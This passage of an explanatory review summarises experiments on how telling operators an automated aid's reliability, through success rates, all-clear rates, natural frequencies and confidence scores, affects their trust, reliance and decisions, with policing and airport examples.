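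It is unclear which part of the script raised trust. The aid may have seemed better than the percentage participants had heard. But the script also explained the false alarms by telling participants that a device that finds more mines will also raise more false alarms. Similar explanations preserved trust in the camouflaged-soldier studies. Testing a script that stated the percentage without mentioning this trade-off would separate the two possibilities.

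The disclosure also affected the participants' decision criterion, which is how much evidence they needed before they reported a mine. A lower score means that a person reports mines more readily. The uninformed group's average fell from 1.12 at the low setting to 1.01 at the high one. The informed group averaged 1.12 and 1.09 respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A participant who copied the aid would have reported 45 mines at the low setting and 57 at the high one, although there were 50 both times. The uninformed participants likewise reported mines more readily when the aid flagged more of them. Knocton and colleagues suggest that this was a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated aid. The informed group's steadier criterion was more reasonable, because mines were equally common at both settings. But the researchers did not measure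 how often participants followed the aid, so the change in criterion is only indirect evidence about reliance.

Informed participants were no better than uninformed ones at telling mines from clutter, and no more confident in their own ability. With the aid, the two groups together were right in 81% of trials at the low setting and 82% at the high one. Without it, they had improved from 70% in the first round to 84% in the second, so by then they were doing about as well alone as with the aid. Their ability to tell mines from clutter was significantly worse at the high setting than in the second unaided round.

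Participants could have done better. If their mistakes and the aid's had been unrelated, a rough calculation suggests that someone who perfectly combined their own judgments with the aid's would have been right about 90% of the time. That would have required knowing which images to overrule the aid on, and a false-alarm rate does not identify them. Participants were also new to the task and received no feedback while using the aid. Knocton and colleagues expect trained sonar operators to spot the aid's errors more quickly.

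Fletcher and colleagues (2017) had already given people information about individual cases in a similar task. Participants looked for targets in simulated sonar images, with rings that showed how likely each signal was to be a real target. According to Du and colleagues, the rings did not seem to help participants tell targets from noise. Schuler adds that the rings changed how readily participants reported a target and where they directed their attention. In both sonar experiments, information about the aid's reliability influenced people's decisions without making them better at telling targets from noise.

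### When operators get feedback

Schuler tested disclosure in a setting where participants could learn from the outcome of each trial. In a simulation designed by Du and colleagues, 78 students steered a swarm of drones while a detector searched photographs for threats. Over 100 trials, the detector caught 40 of 50 threats and gave 20 false alarms. Its alarms were therefore right 67% of the time and its all-clears 75% of the time.

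The study had three groups of 26 students. The first received no reliability figures. The second received the success rate and the all-clear rate as probabilities, and the third received them as frequencies, which some researchers consider easier to understand. The table shows how often the students acted on an alert, or on the absence of one, without looking at the photographs.

| | No figures | Success and all-clear rates | Frequencies |
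|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed without checking, first 25 trials | 33% | 30% | 27% |
| Alerts followed without checking, last 25 trials | 55% | 57% | 55% |
| Silence accepted without checking, first 25 trials | 28% | 29% | 48% |
| Silence accepted without checking, last 25 trials | 42% | 51% | 54% |

The figures had no statistically significant effect on how often students followed alerts or accepted silence, although the differences look larger for silence. The groups' total scores were also similar, averaging 276, 280 and 284 points in the last 25 trials.

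Group averages can hide differences between individuals, so Schuler also counted the students who used the same strategy almost every time. In the last 25 trials, 10 of the 26 students shown frequencies consistently accepted the detector's silence without checking, compared with 5 students shown rates and 4 shown no figures. Over the whole experiment, the frequency format significantly affected the use of this strategy. Students shown figures were also slightly more likely to dismiss an alert without checking, though they rarely did so. Neither change improved scores.

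Schuler suggests the figures helped students settle on a strategy sooner. Between the third and fourth quarters of the experiment, the share of alerts that uninformed students followed without checking rose from 48% to 55%, while the informed groups had already levelled off at 55% to 57%. The suggestion is plausible because the uninformed students had to estimate the detector's reliability from experience. But the pattern is slight, and Schuler says further research needs to confirm it.

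The experiment does not rule out a useful effect of stating reliability. The uninformed group's data came from an earlier experiment in the same dissertation, so the comparison is weaker than one between groups tested together. Schuler also deliberately chose a detector of middling reliability, and even someone who knows the exact figures for such a detector may be unsure whether to follow it or check.

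People respond to a system's actual reliability. In a separate meta-analysis of experiments in which participants did two tasks at once, Schuler found that they were more likely to follow alerts without checking when the success rate was higher, and to accept silence without checking when the all-clear rate was higher. The analysis did not compare informed participants with uninformed ones, so it cannot show how much of this response depends on disclosure. But in Schuler's own experiments, actual reliability influenced behaviour more than the figures students received.

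### Why better ratings may not mean better decisions

Operators who were told how reliable a system was reported higher trust or gave better ratings in studies with camouflaged soldiers, combat identification and sonar images. That may be worthwhile for an employer who wants operators to accept a useful but imperfect system. In the sonar experiment, though, higher trust did not bring better mine detection. Performance did improve in the drone experiment by Walliser and colleagues, so disclosure can help performance but won't necessarily do so.

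Knowing how reliable a system is does not guarantee that a person can detect its failures. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which Merritt and colleagues tracked how people adjusted their trust in an aid and their estimates of its reliability as its performance changed. Merritt's team found no evidence that these adjustments predicted task performance or the ability to spot the aid's failures.

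Another reason is that a reliability figure can change reliance in different directions. The frequencies in Schuler's experiment made some students more willing to accept the absence of an alert and others slightly more willing to dismiss alerts. Those changes could partly cancel out in a measure of overall reliance, even if one was helpful and the other harmful. A police force that showed officers a success rate would therefore need to record what they did after alerts separately from what they did in places with no alert.

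These experiments offer little direct evidence about a system that is right only 40% of the time, the hypothetical figure for predicted hot spots. The aids in the sonar, combat identification and Schuler's drone experiments were right about two-thirds of the time or more. Participants who expected perfection could learn that such an aid made mistakes and still conclude that it was usually right. An officer who learns that 40% of predicted hot spots prove correct will conclude that most are wrong.

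Whether learning a system's reliability rate lowers an officer's trust depends on what the officer believed before. A police force could ask officers to estimate the rate before they are told it, which would show whether the announcement was likely to raise or lower their trust.

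## Which accuracy figure should operators be shown?

The airport detector that Du and colleagues imagine, which is right about 95% of threats and 95% of harmless bags, sounds nearly perfect. An officer who knows this could easily conclude that an alarm has a 95% chance of being right. But if only 1% of bags contain a threat, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.0095}{0.0590} \approx 16\%.$$

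Of 10,000 bags, 100 contain a threat, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises an alarm for 5% of the 9,900 harmless bags, which is 495 bags. The officer therefore hears 590 alarms, of which 95 are real. Most of the alarms are false because harmless bags outnumber threats 99 to 1, even though the detector is equally accurate with both.

Taking the 95% for the chance that an alarm is true is base-rate neglect, the tendency to judge how likely something is without considering how common it is. Du and colleagues explain that officers may not know the base rate, and that people often leave it out even when they know it. People also confuse the chance of an alarm given a threat with the chance of a threat given an alarm, since both seem to describe how well the detector identifies threats. If half of all bags contained a threat, this confusion would do no harm, because 95% of this detector's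 alarms would be right. The confusion becomes more serious as threats become rarer.

The available figures are often detection rates. Du and colleagues give the example of an HIV test introduced to doctors as 99% accurate, meaning that it is positive for 99% of infected patients and negative for 99% of healthy ones. If one in 1,000 of the people tested is infected (a hypothetical rate), only about 9% of positive results are right. A manufacturer can measure the two 99% figures without knowing how common the disease is among a particular doctor's patients. To get the success rate, someone has to factor in the local base rate or record how the alerts turned out.

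### An experiment with three kinds of figure

Du and colleagues tested whether the choice of figure affects what operators do. Sixty students performed the drone task from the first section, in which they had to leave the steering display to check photographs for a threat. Each trial lasted ten seconds, and every switch between displays took half a second. Students could earn up to ten points for steering and five for correctly deciding whether there was a threat. They lost half a point for each second they took to report a real threat. High scorers could receive a cash bonus.

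Each student completed 50 trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a stronger one. Both sets contained 15 threats, a base rate of 30%. The researchers told one group the detector's overall accuracy, another its success and all-clear rates, and the third its detection rate and correct-rejection rate (the share of threat-free trials in which it gave no alarm). They made sure that students could calculate their group's figures from an example, and kept the detector's figures on the screen throughout. They did not tell any group the base rate.

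| | Overall accuracy | Success and all-clear rates | Detection and correct-rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker detector: figures shown | 74% | 54% and 92% | 87% and 69% |
| Alerts followed without checking | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| Silence accepted without checking | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Average score per trial, out of 15 | 10.6 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| Stronger detector: figures shown | 90% | 78% and 97% | 93% and 89% |
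| Alerts followed without checking | 58% | 48% | 55% |
| Silence accepted without checking | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Average score per trial, out of 15 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.4 |

The kind of accuracy figure shown made a large difference to how often students relied on the detector's silence, especially with the weaker detector. It had no statistically significant effect on trust or on how often they followed alerts without checking. The group shown detection and correct-rejection rates scored lowest, and the other two groups scored about the same as each other. All three groups identified threats about equally well, but the lowest-scoring group lost points on steering. Its members spent more time away from the steering display, mostly to check photographs that the detector had correctly passed as clear.

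The students may have taken whichever number they had as the chance that the detector was right at that moment. With the weaker detector, the numbers that seemed to apply to silence were 92%, 74% and 69%, and students accepted silence in 84%, 47% and 38% of cases respectively. The order was the same with the stronger detector. The group that saw the lowest number for alerts, the 54% success rate, also followed the fewest alerts without checking, although that difference could be due to chance. If this explanation is right, success and all-clear rates have the advantage that operators who take them at face value are correct.

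Du and colleagues call this advantage "directness", because operators can use the figure without combining it with anything else. Overall accuracy is also fairly direct, but it lacks "granularity" because it is the same number whether or not the system gives an alert.

Every group in the experiment saw a figure, so it cannot show whether giving operators detection rates is worse than giving them no figure, or whether giving them success and all-clear rates is better. Schuler compared showing a figure with showing none and found no significant effect, but the all-clear rate there was only 75%, which gave students much less reason to stop checking than the 92% here.

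### How often should the students have checked?

Du and colleagues treat the success and all-clear rates as the ideal shares of alerts and silences to follow. They reason that if the all-clear rate is 92%, an operator needs to check only 8 of 100 silent cases, and that the airport officer needs to check only 16 of 100 alarms. This is probability matching, and an officer who checked 16 of the alarms at random would find, on average, fewer than three of the 16 threats. They note that their airport calculation leaves out the harm of missing a threat, but the decision should depend on that harm. The officer has to check about six alarms to find one threat, so if finding a threat is worth more than six checks, the officer should check every alarm.

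The experiment's scoring allows a similar calculation for the students. In a pilot study, people steered 3.7 points worse per trial when they also had to look for threats, so a check probably lowered the steering score by about that much. With the weaker detector, only 2 of 26 silent trials contained a threat, and checking a silent trial gained less than 0.4 points on average. Checking an alert could gain at most 2.3 points on average, by preventing a false report on the 11 of 24 alerts that were wrong. On these estimates, the best strategy was never to check. A student who followed every alert and accepted every silence would have scored roughly 12.4 points per trial, compared with 11.0 for the best group.

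The main finding therefore holds without the matching assumption. Students who knew the all-clear rate accepted silence more often, which was the better choice in this game, although the ideal was to accept it 100% of the time, not 92%. The result for alerts changes under this benchmark, because all three groups checked far too many of them, and the group that knew the success rate may have checked the most. Du and colleagues report that students found the steering boring and preferred looking at the photographs, even when they knew this was not the best strategy.

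Students lost five points for each missed threat and five for each false report. At an airport, a missed bomb is far worse than an unnecessary search, so these results don't imply that officers should stop checking bags.

Operators who have their own evidence need a more general benchmark. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes an ideal operator who, after an alert, replaces the base rate with the success rate and then decides how much evidence to require before acting to get the best average result. The better this operator is at detecting events unaided, the less the alert should influence the decision, so two officers who know the same success rate could be right to respond to an alert differently. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses this to measure compliance by comparing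 how much evidence a person requires after an alert with how much would be best.

The model also limits what any accuracy figure can achieve. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell events from non-events with a quantity called *d′*, which is zero for someone who guesses. For a person and a system working together,

$$d'_{\text{together}} \le \sqrt{d'^{\,2}_{\text{person}} + d'^{\,2}_{\text{system}}}.$$

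If the operator and the system each have a *d′* of 1.5, the value for the weaker detector in the drone experiment, together they can reach about 2.1 at most. The stronger detector had a *d′* of 3 by itself. Showing operators a better accuracy figure can help them get closer to the limit, but only a better system or a more skilled operator can raise it.

### What each figure leaves out

Students shown overall accuracy scored about as well as those shown success and all-clear rates, but overall accuracy becomes less informative when events are rare. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) used a similar threat detector, one version of which was right in 62 of 100 trials. It raised 8 true alerts and 36 false ones, missed 2 threats and was correctly silent 54 times. Its alerts were therefore right 18% of the time, and it was right 96% of the time when it stayed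 silent. An operator who assumed 62% accuracy in both cases would trust the alerts far too much and the silence far too little.

Some accuracy claims do not specify which kind of accuracy they mean. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* discusses Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used to score people in Gaza as possible militants. Military sources claimed that it was about 90% accurate, but the paper notes that the claim is unvalidated and does not state what the 90% is a percentage of. Lavender reportedly produced about 37,000 potential targets. If 90% of those people were militants, about 3,700 were not. If the figure instead means that Lavender identified 90% of all militants, it does not limit how many other people the system could have wrongly marked.

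The success rate is also incomplete, because it leaves out the events that the system misses. In the hot-spot example from the first section, the system gave 10 of its 30 flagged boxes a 60% chance of a burglary and the rest 30%. If it flagged only those 10, its success rate would rise from 40% to 60%, but it would catch 6 of the 20 burglaries instead of 12. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same trade-off in systems that flag people. With stricter criteria, these systems miss more of the real targets, which can slow or stall the improvement in the success rate.

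The person who decides how many cars should patrol outside the flagged boxes needs the detection rate, because with 30 flags a day, 8 of the 20 burglaries happen where the system raised no alert. The rate is of little use to an officer already in a flagged box.

An all-clear rate means little without the base rate beside it. At the imagined airport, the detector's all-clear rate is 99.95%, compared with 99% for a device that raises alarms at random. This difference of less than one percentage point means that one in 1,882 cleared bags contains a threat, instead of one in 100.

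Du and colleagues expect success and all-clear rates to be even more useful when events are rarer, because the system is then silent most of the time and operators can save more effort by relying on it. This is plausible for operators who check too much, as the students did. But operators who already treat silence as proof of safety check too little, and an all-clear rate of 99.95% would encourage them to continue, although the detector still misses 5 of every 100 threats.

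### Counts and pictures

The count of 10,000 bags uses natural frequencies, which present probabilities as numbers of cases from a single population. Du and colleagues gave students percentages, but they suggest trying natural frequencies because earlier research found that people reason more accurately with them. They cite Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, and a later study of managers by Hoffrage and colleagues.

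Natural frequencies help because they include the base rate. If operators read that 95 of the 100 dangerous bags and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones set off the alarm, they only have to compare 95 with the total of 590 alarms. Rewriting the percentages as "95 of every 100 dangerous bags" and "5 of every 100 harmless bags" does not help in the same way, because it makes the two groups look equally large. A reader who compares 95 with 5 will again conclude that 95% of alarms are right.

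An operator who already has the success rate does not need this calculation. That may be one reason the frequency format in Schuler's experiment did not improve scores, since all the informed students had success and all-clear rates in some form. Natural frequencies should be more useful for explaining to operators why a "95% accurate" detector produces mostly false alarms. They also show how much evidence is behind a figure, since a success rate of 40% could come from 2 correct alerts out of 5 or from 400 out of 1,000.

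The combat identification experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson examined how the figure was displayed. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises what seems to be the same experiment for the Canadian defence research agency. Bryant reports that participants were better at telling friend from foe when a graphic degraded to convey reliability, and that they relied on the information more appropriately when it was integrated with the rest of the display.

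Integrated displays may work better because operators see the reliability figure when they need it. A soldier deciding whether to fire has little time to look for it elsewhere on the screen. For a patrol officer, the equivalent would be a map with the success rate printed beside each flagged box, rather than a figure announced at the morning briefing. No experiment described here has compared the two.

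### Figures for single alerts and kinds of case

Graded alarms, such as "caution" and "warning", give operators some information about each alert. Du and colleagues cite experiments on such alarms by Sorkin and colleagues (1988), Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) and Yang and colleagues (2017). People generally trusted the higher-probability alerts more and were more willing to depend on them.

Grades improve decisions only if some alerts are worth acting on and others are not. In the hot-spot example, the system could issue a "warning" for the 10 boxes with a 60% chance of a burglary and a "caution" for the 20 with a 30% chance. The grades make no difference to a quick patrol pass, because it is worth making whenever the chance of a burglary is above 17%, and every box meets that threshold. They do help with a longer stakeout that gains one unit if there is a burglary and loses one if there is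 not. An officer who knew only the 40% overall success rate would rightly watch none of the boxes, because watching all 30 would lose 6 units on average. An officer who saw the grades could watch only the 10 "warning" boxes and gain 2 units on average.

More detailed information does not always help. Fletcher and colleagues added probability rings to sonar images, but the rings did not make people better at finding targets. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had more success with a display of a system's changing confidence, and Du and colleagues count their study among those in which such information helped people adjust their trust and reliance.

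People sometimes make better decisions with less detail. In a randomised experiment by Ruru Hoong, loan specialists made better decisions when they saw a coarse version of an AI system's risk score than when they saw the exact score or only the loan application. Since the exact score contains more information, the specialists were presumably not using it well. The experiment divided the scores at a threshold derived from theory, so seeing only the category may have spared the specialists some of the work of weighing the score. A badly placed threshold would not have this benefit. The specialists also differed considerably in how they made decisions, and Hoong finds that choosing the categories separately for each specialist can improve results further.

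Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) suggest one reason why people make poor use of exact predictions. In their research on fact-checking, people responded too little when the AI was confident, mainly because they overestimated the quality of their own information and less because they underestimated the AI. Telling them how accurate the system is would address only the smaller cause. The best policy in the study was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people, who would see its full prediction. But showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the work. A police force could not divide patrols like this, because an officer has to go to the box however confident the system is.

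Operators could also be shown separate success rates for kinds of case they can recognise. Suppose 15 of the 30 flagged boxes are on residential streets, where 9 predictions prove right, and the other 15 are around the railway station, where 3 do. The overall success rate is still 40%, but it is 60% on the residential streets and 20% around the station. These figures come from records of what happened, so they can reveal a weakness even when the system's confidence scores do not. They would also have helped the operator in the second section, who lost most by following the system in unusual cases where it was usually wrong.

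There is little direct evidence on whether operators make good use of accuracy figures that vary with the situation. The drone experiment used a simple version, with one figure for when the system gave an alert (the success rate) and another for when it didn't (the all-clear rate), and students responded to the difference. Bagheri and Jamieson came closer in their flight simulation by telling participants how the automation's reliability depended on the context, but the figures they gave were vague and brought no clear benefit.

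Dividing the record also means that each figure is based on fewer cases. If 3 of 15 predictions around the station were right, the true success rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48% (a 95% confidence interval). For 9 of 15 on the residential streets, the range is 32% to 84%, so the two areas might not differ. With 100 predictions of each kind and the same success rates, the ranges would narrow to about 13% to 29% and 50% to 70%. A force with 30 flagged boxes a day could collect that many in a week if someone recorded the outcome in every box. A hospital whose system raised one alert a month for a rare condition would need more than eight years to collect 100.

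## What happens to the stated figure once operators see the system at work?

When operators have seen only a few cases, the accuracy they observe may be far from the stated figure. Suppose that 40% of predicted hot spots prove right, and that many officers each follow up five predictions and learn all five outcomes. About 8% of the officers will find that none came true, and about 9% will find that four or five did. The first group may decide that the program is useless, and the second that it is excellent.

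People make systematically different decisions when they are told the chances than when they learn them from experience. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap. In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues applied the idea to warnings about phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to steal passwords. Their experiment compared people who read how reliable the warnings were with people who found out by using them. They note that most earlier research varied reliability only through experience, although an employer could often just tell operators the figure.

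Many operators hear an accuracy figure first and then work with the system, so they have to decide how much weight to give the figure and how much to give their own experience.

### Speed dates and a stated accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three large experiments on this question. In the first, 1,994 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each made predictions about 40 real speed dates. For each date, they read a profile of one of the two people, including how that person had rated the other, and predicted whether he or she would want another date. They then saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could change their own.

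Some participants were told nothing about the model's accuracy. Others read that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large data set, and saw a reminder with every prediction. These statements were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies, measured on 500 daters. But everyone saw the same predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment, so the stated accuracy was the only systematic difference between the groups.

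Participants received no feedback on individual dates. After the first 20, a screen showed them their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% for every participant. They then judged the other 20.

In the first half, participants who had read that the model was right 90% or 95% of the time followed it more often than the others. Those who had read 60% or 70% behaved much like those who had read no figure. People without a figure may have already expected a mediocre model, or participants may have paid little attention to an unimpressive number. The researchers did not ask about expectations beforehand, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Some participants could earn up to $4 in bonuses beyond a flat $1.50, but the bonuses had no detectable effect on how often they followed the model.

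The stated figure mattered less after the feedback screen. The table shows how much of the variation between participants it accounted for.

| | First 20 dates | Last 20 dates |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switch fraction | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

These percentages make the decline look steeper than it was, because they depend on the square of the differences between groups. A fall from 6.1% to 1.4% means the differences in switching roughly halved, if participants otherwise varied as much as before. Most of the differences that remained statistically significant were between people who had read a stated accuracy of 60% and people who had read 90% or 95%.

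Twenty dates are little evidence of a model's accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 about 13% of the time, so the 80% record was consistent with the 90% claim. If the new dates were like those in the test data, the best estimate would combine the 20 new dates with the 500 test cases. The 90% model would then have been right in 466 of 520 cases (90%) and the 60% model in 316 (61%). On this reasoning, the feedback should have left the groups almost as far apart as before.

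A model may perform worse on new cases than it did in testing, and then the new cases deserve more weight. Yin and colleagues think the participants' behaviour is probably desirable in such situations. They also warn that people may wrongly distrust an accurate model if its first few predictions are wrong.

The researchers call the 80% "observed accuracy", but participants read it in a summary on a screen and did not watch the model succeed or fail date by date. The experiment therefore compared two stated figures, one for a data set participants had never seen and one for the 20 dates they had just judged. The second had a strong influence despite the small sample. Police officers might similarly pay more attention to last month's results from their own district than to a vendor's figure from another city.

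### When the record contradicts the figure

In the second experiment, 757 new participants read that the model was either 60% or 90% accurate. The feedback screen then showed a record of either 55% or 100%. After a perfect record, people who had read 90% still followed the model more often than people who had read 60%. After a 55% record, there was no detectable difference between the two groups.

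Participants had good reason to abandon the 90% figure after seeing the model get only 11 of 20 dates right (55%). A model with 90% accuracy would score 11 or lower only about 6 times in 100,000, so the stated figure did not fit these dates. A model with 60% accuracy would score that low about 40% of the time.

The third experiment complicates this result. Its 1,042 participants read that the model was 50% or 90% accurate, then saw it get 55%, 80% or 100% of its predictions right in the first half. In the second half, everyone saw the same predictions. A better record made people follow the model more, whichever figure they had read. But the stated figure still had an effect after every record, including 55%.

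Stating an accuracy of 50% rather than 90% still made a difference after participants had seen the system be right 55% of the time, which is puzzling because stating 60% rather than 90% had not. Yin and colleagues suspect that the wider gap made the effect large enough to detect. Larger groups do not explain the result, since those in the third experiment were slightly smaller on average (174 people compared with 189).

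Other explanations are possible. Tossing a coin would get about 50% of yes-or-no questions right, so participants may have regarded a 50% model as worthless and a 60% model as merely weak. In the second half, the model with the 55% record also stayed at 55% in the second experiment but improved to 80% in the third, so participants in the second experiment saw more predictions that might have looked wrong. The 60% and 90% figures may still have had a small effect that the second experiment missed. The results therefore don't establish a level of observed accuracy below which a stated figure stops mattering.

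### Comparing the model's record with one's own

In the first experiment, every group agreed with the model more often after seeing the feedback, including people who had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate and then learned that it had achieved only 80%. If they had compared this result with the stated accuracy, they should have agreed with the model less often.

Yin and colleagues suggest that people compared the model's record with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants were at least as accurate as the model, so the feedback screen showed nearly everyone that the model was more accurate than they were.

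The researchers looked more closely at participants whose own accuracy fell between the stated figure and the model's record. For example, someone might have read that the model was 60% accurate, been right 70% of the time themselves and then seen the model be right 80% of the time. This person had reason to keep their own answers until they saw the model's record, which gave them reason to switch. Among such participants who had read the 60% figure, the share of disagreements in which they switched to the model's answer rose by 15 percentage points for the 75 on flat pay and by 11 points for the 71 who could earn bonuses.

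This evidence is suggestive. The analysis was exploratory, and every participant saw the feedback screen, so growing familiarity with the model could account for some of the increase. In the second experiment, however, people who had read that the model was 90% accurate, then saw that it had been right 55% of the time and that they had done even worse, did not start following it significantly more. The large gap between the two figures may have made them distrust a model that was still better than they were. If so, an exaggerated figure can discourage people from using advice that would help them.

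Even after the feedback, no group in the first experiment switched to the model's answer in more than about 60% of its disagreements on average. On yes-or-no questions, if the model is more accurate overall than a person, it is right in more than half of their disagreements. Almost all participants would therefore have done better by always switching than by never switching. They may not have switched more often partly because people often overestimate their own skill.

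Yin and colleagues recommend asking people to make their own predictions before they use a model, so that they can see how often they are right. A police force could ask officers to mark where they expect burglaries, then compare their record with the program's. If 15% of the officers' choices proved right (a hypothetical rate), the program's 40% would look much better than it does when officers compare it with an imagined 100%.

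### Confidence in single predictions

A prediction's confidence score seems more relevant to the decision at hand than the model's average accuracy. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) tested whether people who had both would give the score more weight. In the study, 1,224 online workers judged 40 speed dates with a model whose stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. After 20 dates, they learned that the model had been right 55% or 95% of the time. Every prediction came with a confidence score, which was always between 0.5 and 0.8 for some workers and between 0.8 and 1 for others.

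Before the feedback, the scores affected participants' beliefs more than their actions. Among people whose model would turn out to be right 55% of the time, those who saw high scores rated its predictions 7.2 percentage points more likely to be right, but did not reliably follow them more often. In the same part of the experiment, a stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised belief by only 2.7 points, but the switch fraction by 5.5 points.

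The next table shows how much of the variation between participants each kind of information accounted for after the feedback. It is based on results that Rechkemmer and Yin published with the paper.

| | Observed accuracy | Stated accuracy | Confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that predictions were right | 4.4% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| Agreement fraction | 2.9% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Switch fraction | 12.6% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
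| Self-reported trust | 12.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Observed accuracy influenced switching far more than any other factor. Its effect was 0.75 standard deviations, about four times the 0.19 for stated accuracy. The comparison slightly favours observed accuracy, because the two observed accuracies were 40 points apart and the two stated accuracies only 30. Stated accuracy had more influence when observed accuracy was high, much as Yin and colleagues had found.

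Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that participants saw accuracy as a fact and confidence as only the model's own estimate. They also think the score may have anchored the belief rating, because participants saw it shortly before giving that rating on the same scale from 0 to 1.

Participants had good reasons to disregard the scores. Some saw a model that gave every prediction a confidence score of at least 80% but was right 55% of the time. For three of the four models, the scores were only weakly related to whether a prediction was right. Because the experiment compared people who saw generally high scores with people who saw generally low ones, it does not show whether operators follow a system more when its score is unusually high. Scoring each case is mainly meant to achieve this.

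Other evidence on confidence information is mixed. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that confidence information did not help people decide when to use advice on managing uncrewed vehicles, and did not change their trust. Earlier experiments with likelihood alarms found benefits, and the paper suggests that this may be because participants in those experiments had a second task. Operators with less time to check advice may depend more on confidence information.

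### False figures and changing systems

The stated figure may be wrong from the start. In the warehouse experiment mentioned earlier, some participants heard that the aid's reliability was 60% or 90%, when it was actually 75%. Barg-Walkow and Rogers, in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, ran one version over two days and another over four, much longer than most experiments of this kind.

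At first, participants expected the aid to be as reliable as they had been told. After the first day, the estimates of those told 90% did not differ detectably from the true 75%. Those told 60% were still underestimating the aid after four days. Use of the aid generally stayed the same or increased as participants gained experience.

One possible reason for the difference is that errors are easier to notice than correct advice. Someone who expects 90% will notice more errors than expected and lower the estimate, while someone who expects 60% will also see errors, which seem to confirm the low figure. Experiments by Yu and colleagues, as described by Yin and colleagues, support this explanation. Participants used a simulated system for finding faulty goods on a production line and had no stated figure. Their trust settled at a level that reflected the system's accuracy, but failures affected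 their trust more than successes did.

In the experiment, the higher figure hardly changed how people used the aid, so employers have little reason to think it is safer to exaggerate, even if operators will correct a high figure but not a low one. Exaggeration could also lead to bad decisions before operators correct for it, such as searches that the true success rate would not justify.

A correct figure can also become wrong as the system changes. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, reports two experiments. In the first, participants identified the dominant colour in an image with the help of automated recommendations. Over 300 trials, the system's reliability fell from 100% to 50% for one group and rose from 50% to 100% for the other. Trust fell in both groups, even though the second group ended with a perfect system. In the second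 experiment, trust rose when the system improved from 70% to 100%. The researchers conclude that people should only start using a system once it is reliable enough.

The difference between starting at 50% and starting at 70% may reflect how useful the advice was. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Wickens and Dixon suggesting that people can perform worse with automation than without it if its reliability is below about 70% to 75%. This range does not apply directly to a success rate, because a system with a much lower success rate can still be useful when events are rare.

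In two other experiments, trust did not follow changes in the system's reliability. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants received immediate feedback on their performance. The system's initial reliability affected their trust, but trust did not change to match later changes in reliability, although their performance did. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* found no significant difference in trust between people whose system improved and people whose system got worse, and no significant change in trust during the experiment. Trust ratings are therefore a poor way to detect that a system has changed, and officers may not notice if an update improves their police force's forecasting program.

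### Operators who rarely learn whether an alert was right

All participants in the first speed-dating experiments eventually learned how often the model had been right, but many operators don't. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the example of a college that uses a model to help select students. If the college rejects an applicant, it will never find out how that person would have done.

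Without such information, people may judge a system by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin tested this with 301 online workers and another set of speed dates. For the first 20 dates, most people in a pilot study had felt sure of their answer, though they were not always right. Depending on the group, the model gave the majority's answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. The researchers chose its predictions so that it was right 70% of the time in every group, and never told participants how accurate it was.

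Everyone then judged the same 10 difficult dates with the same advice. People whose model had agreed with them more often thought it was more accurate and followed it more, whether its advice was right or wrong. The three models were equally accurate, although agreement is a useful clue when a person's confident judgements are usually right. Similarly, an officer who is sure that burglars operate around the railway station may trust a program that flags the station and dismiss a more accurate one that flags quiet streets.

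In another experiment, with 402 participants, Lu and Yin varied how sure people felt when they agreed with the model and when they disagreed with it. People who mostly felt sure when they agreed relied on the model less if they also felt sure when they disagreed. There was no such drop in reliance among people who mostly felt unsure when they agreed. Operators who doubt their own judgment may therefore not become suspicious when the system contradicts something they know. This evidence is weaker, because the groups unexpectedly differed in how often they agreed with the model, and the researchers had to leave out 94 people to make them comparable.

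People can use a model's stated accuracy, rather than how often it agrees with them, to decide whether to follow it. In a further experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 participants after the first 20 dates that the model had been right about either 50% or 80% of them. Participants followed the more accurate model more often, and how much it had agreed with them no longer had a significant effect overall on how often they followed it. When the model had been right 80% of the time, participants who had agreed with it more often seemed to follow it slightly less, although this difference could be due to chance.

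Disagreement with an accurate model could increase reliance on it, because a participant who often disagrees with such a model cannot be very accurate. Suppose the model is right about 16 of 20 dates and a participant disagrees with it on 10. At best, the participant is right on the four dates the model got wrong and wrong on the other six disagreements, which gives a score of 14 out of 20, or 70%. Someone who disagreed on only four dates could have scored anywhere from 60% to 100%. Participants received no feedback on their own accuracy, but those who had often disagreed with a good model could infer that they were probably less accurate than it was.

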